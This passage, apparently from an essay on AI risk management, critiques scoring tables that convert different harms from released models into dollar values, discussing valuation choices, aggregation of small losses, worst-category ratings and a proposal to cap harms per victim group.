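The table can add up different harms only because it gives each one a dollar value. That is reasonable for stolen money, but putting $10,000 on the harm to a teenager whose classmates have passed round a fake sexual picture of her is a moral judgement. If the table used $150,000, the minimum damages in the DEFIANCE Act, the image editor would score 1.35 million points, more than 13 times as many as the cyber model. Damages are partly meant to deter, so they don't measure harm exactly, but the example shows how much the scores depend on whose valuation a developer uses.

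The developer shouldn't choose that valuation alone. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) argue that deciding whether a risk is acceptable takes both technical and moral judgement. They argue that under the EU's AI Act, the moral judgement should reflect what society finds acceptable, not just the views of a company's safety team or managers. Engineers in older industries can often look up a limit in an approved standard, but developers of general-purpose AI can't do this yet.

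Adding up harms can also let many small losses outweigh a few terrible ones. Suppose that competition from the music generator costs 100,000 musicians $150 each a year. That adds 15,000 points and moves the generator from last place to third, above the voice cloner. Some people would object that losing customers to a cheaper product isn't the kind of harm a release policy should prevent, and the formula omits customers' savings, which would count as a benefit. Others would reply that the musicians' work helped to train the product. The formula can't resolve this disagreement. Murray and colleagues also don't claim that their method works for this kind of disruption, because the disruption spreads through a labour market over years instead of following from a single event.

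OpenAI used to rate a model by its worst risk category. This avoids adding unlike harms together, but a model with one serious risk would get the same rating as a model with four.

A better approach is to keep the harms separate for as long as possible. A developer could publish an estimate for each group of victims and set a limit on each, so that benefits to customers could never excuse unlimited harm to women whose photographs are online. The developer would need a common unit only when it had to choose between two models, for example because its safety team had time to test only one that month. It should then publish the weights it used, so that someone who thinks $10,000 is far too low for a fake sexual image could put in a different figure and see whether the order changes.
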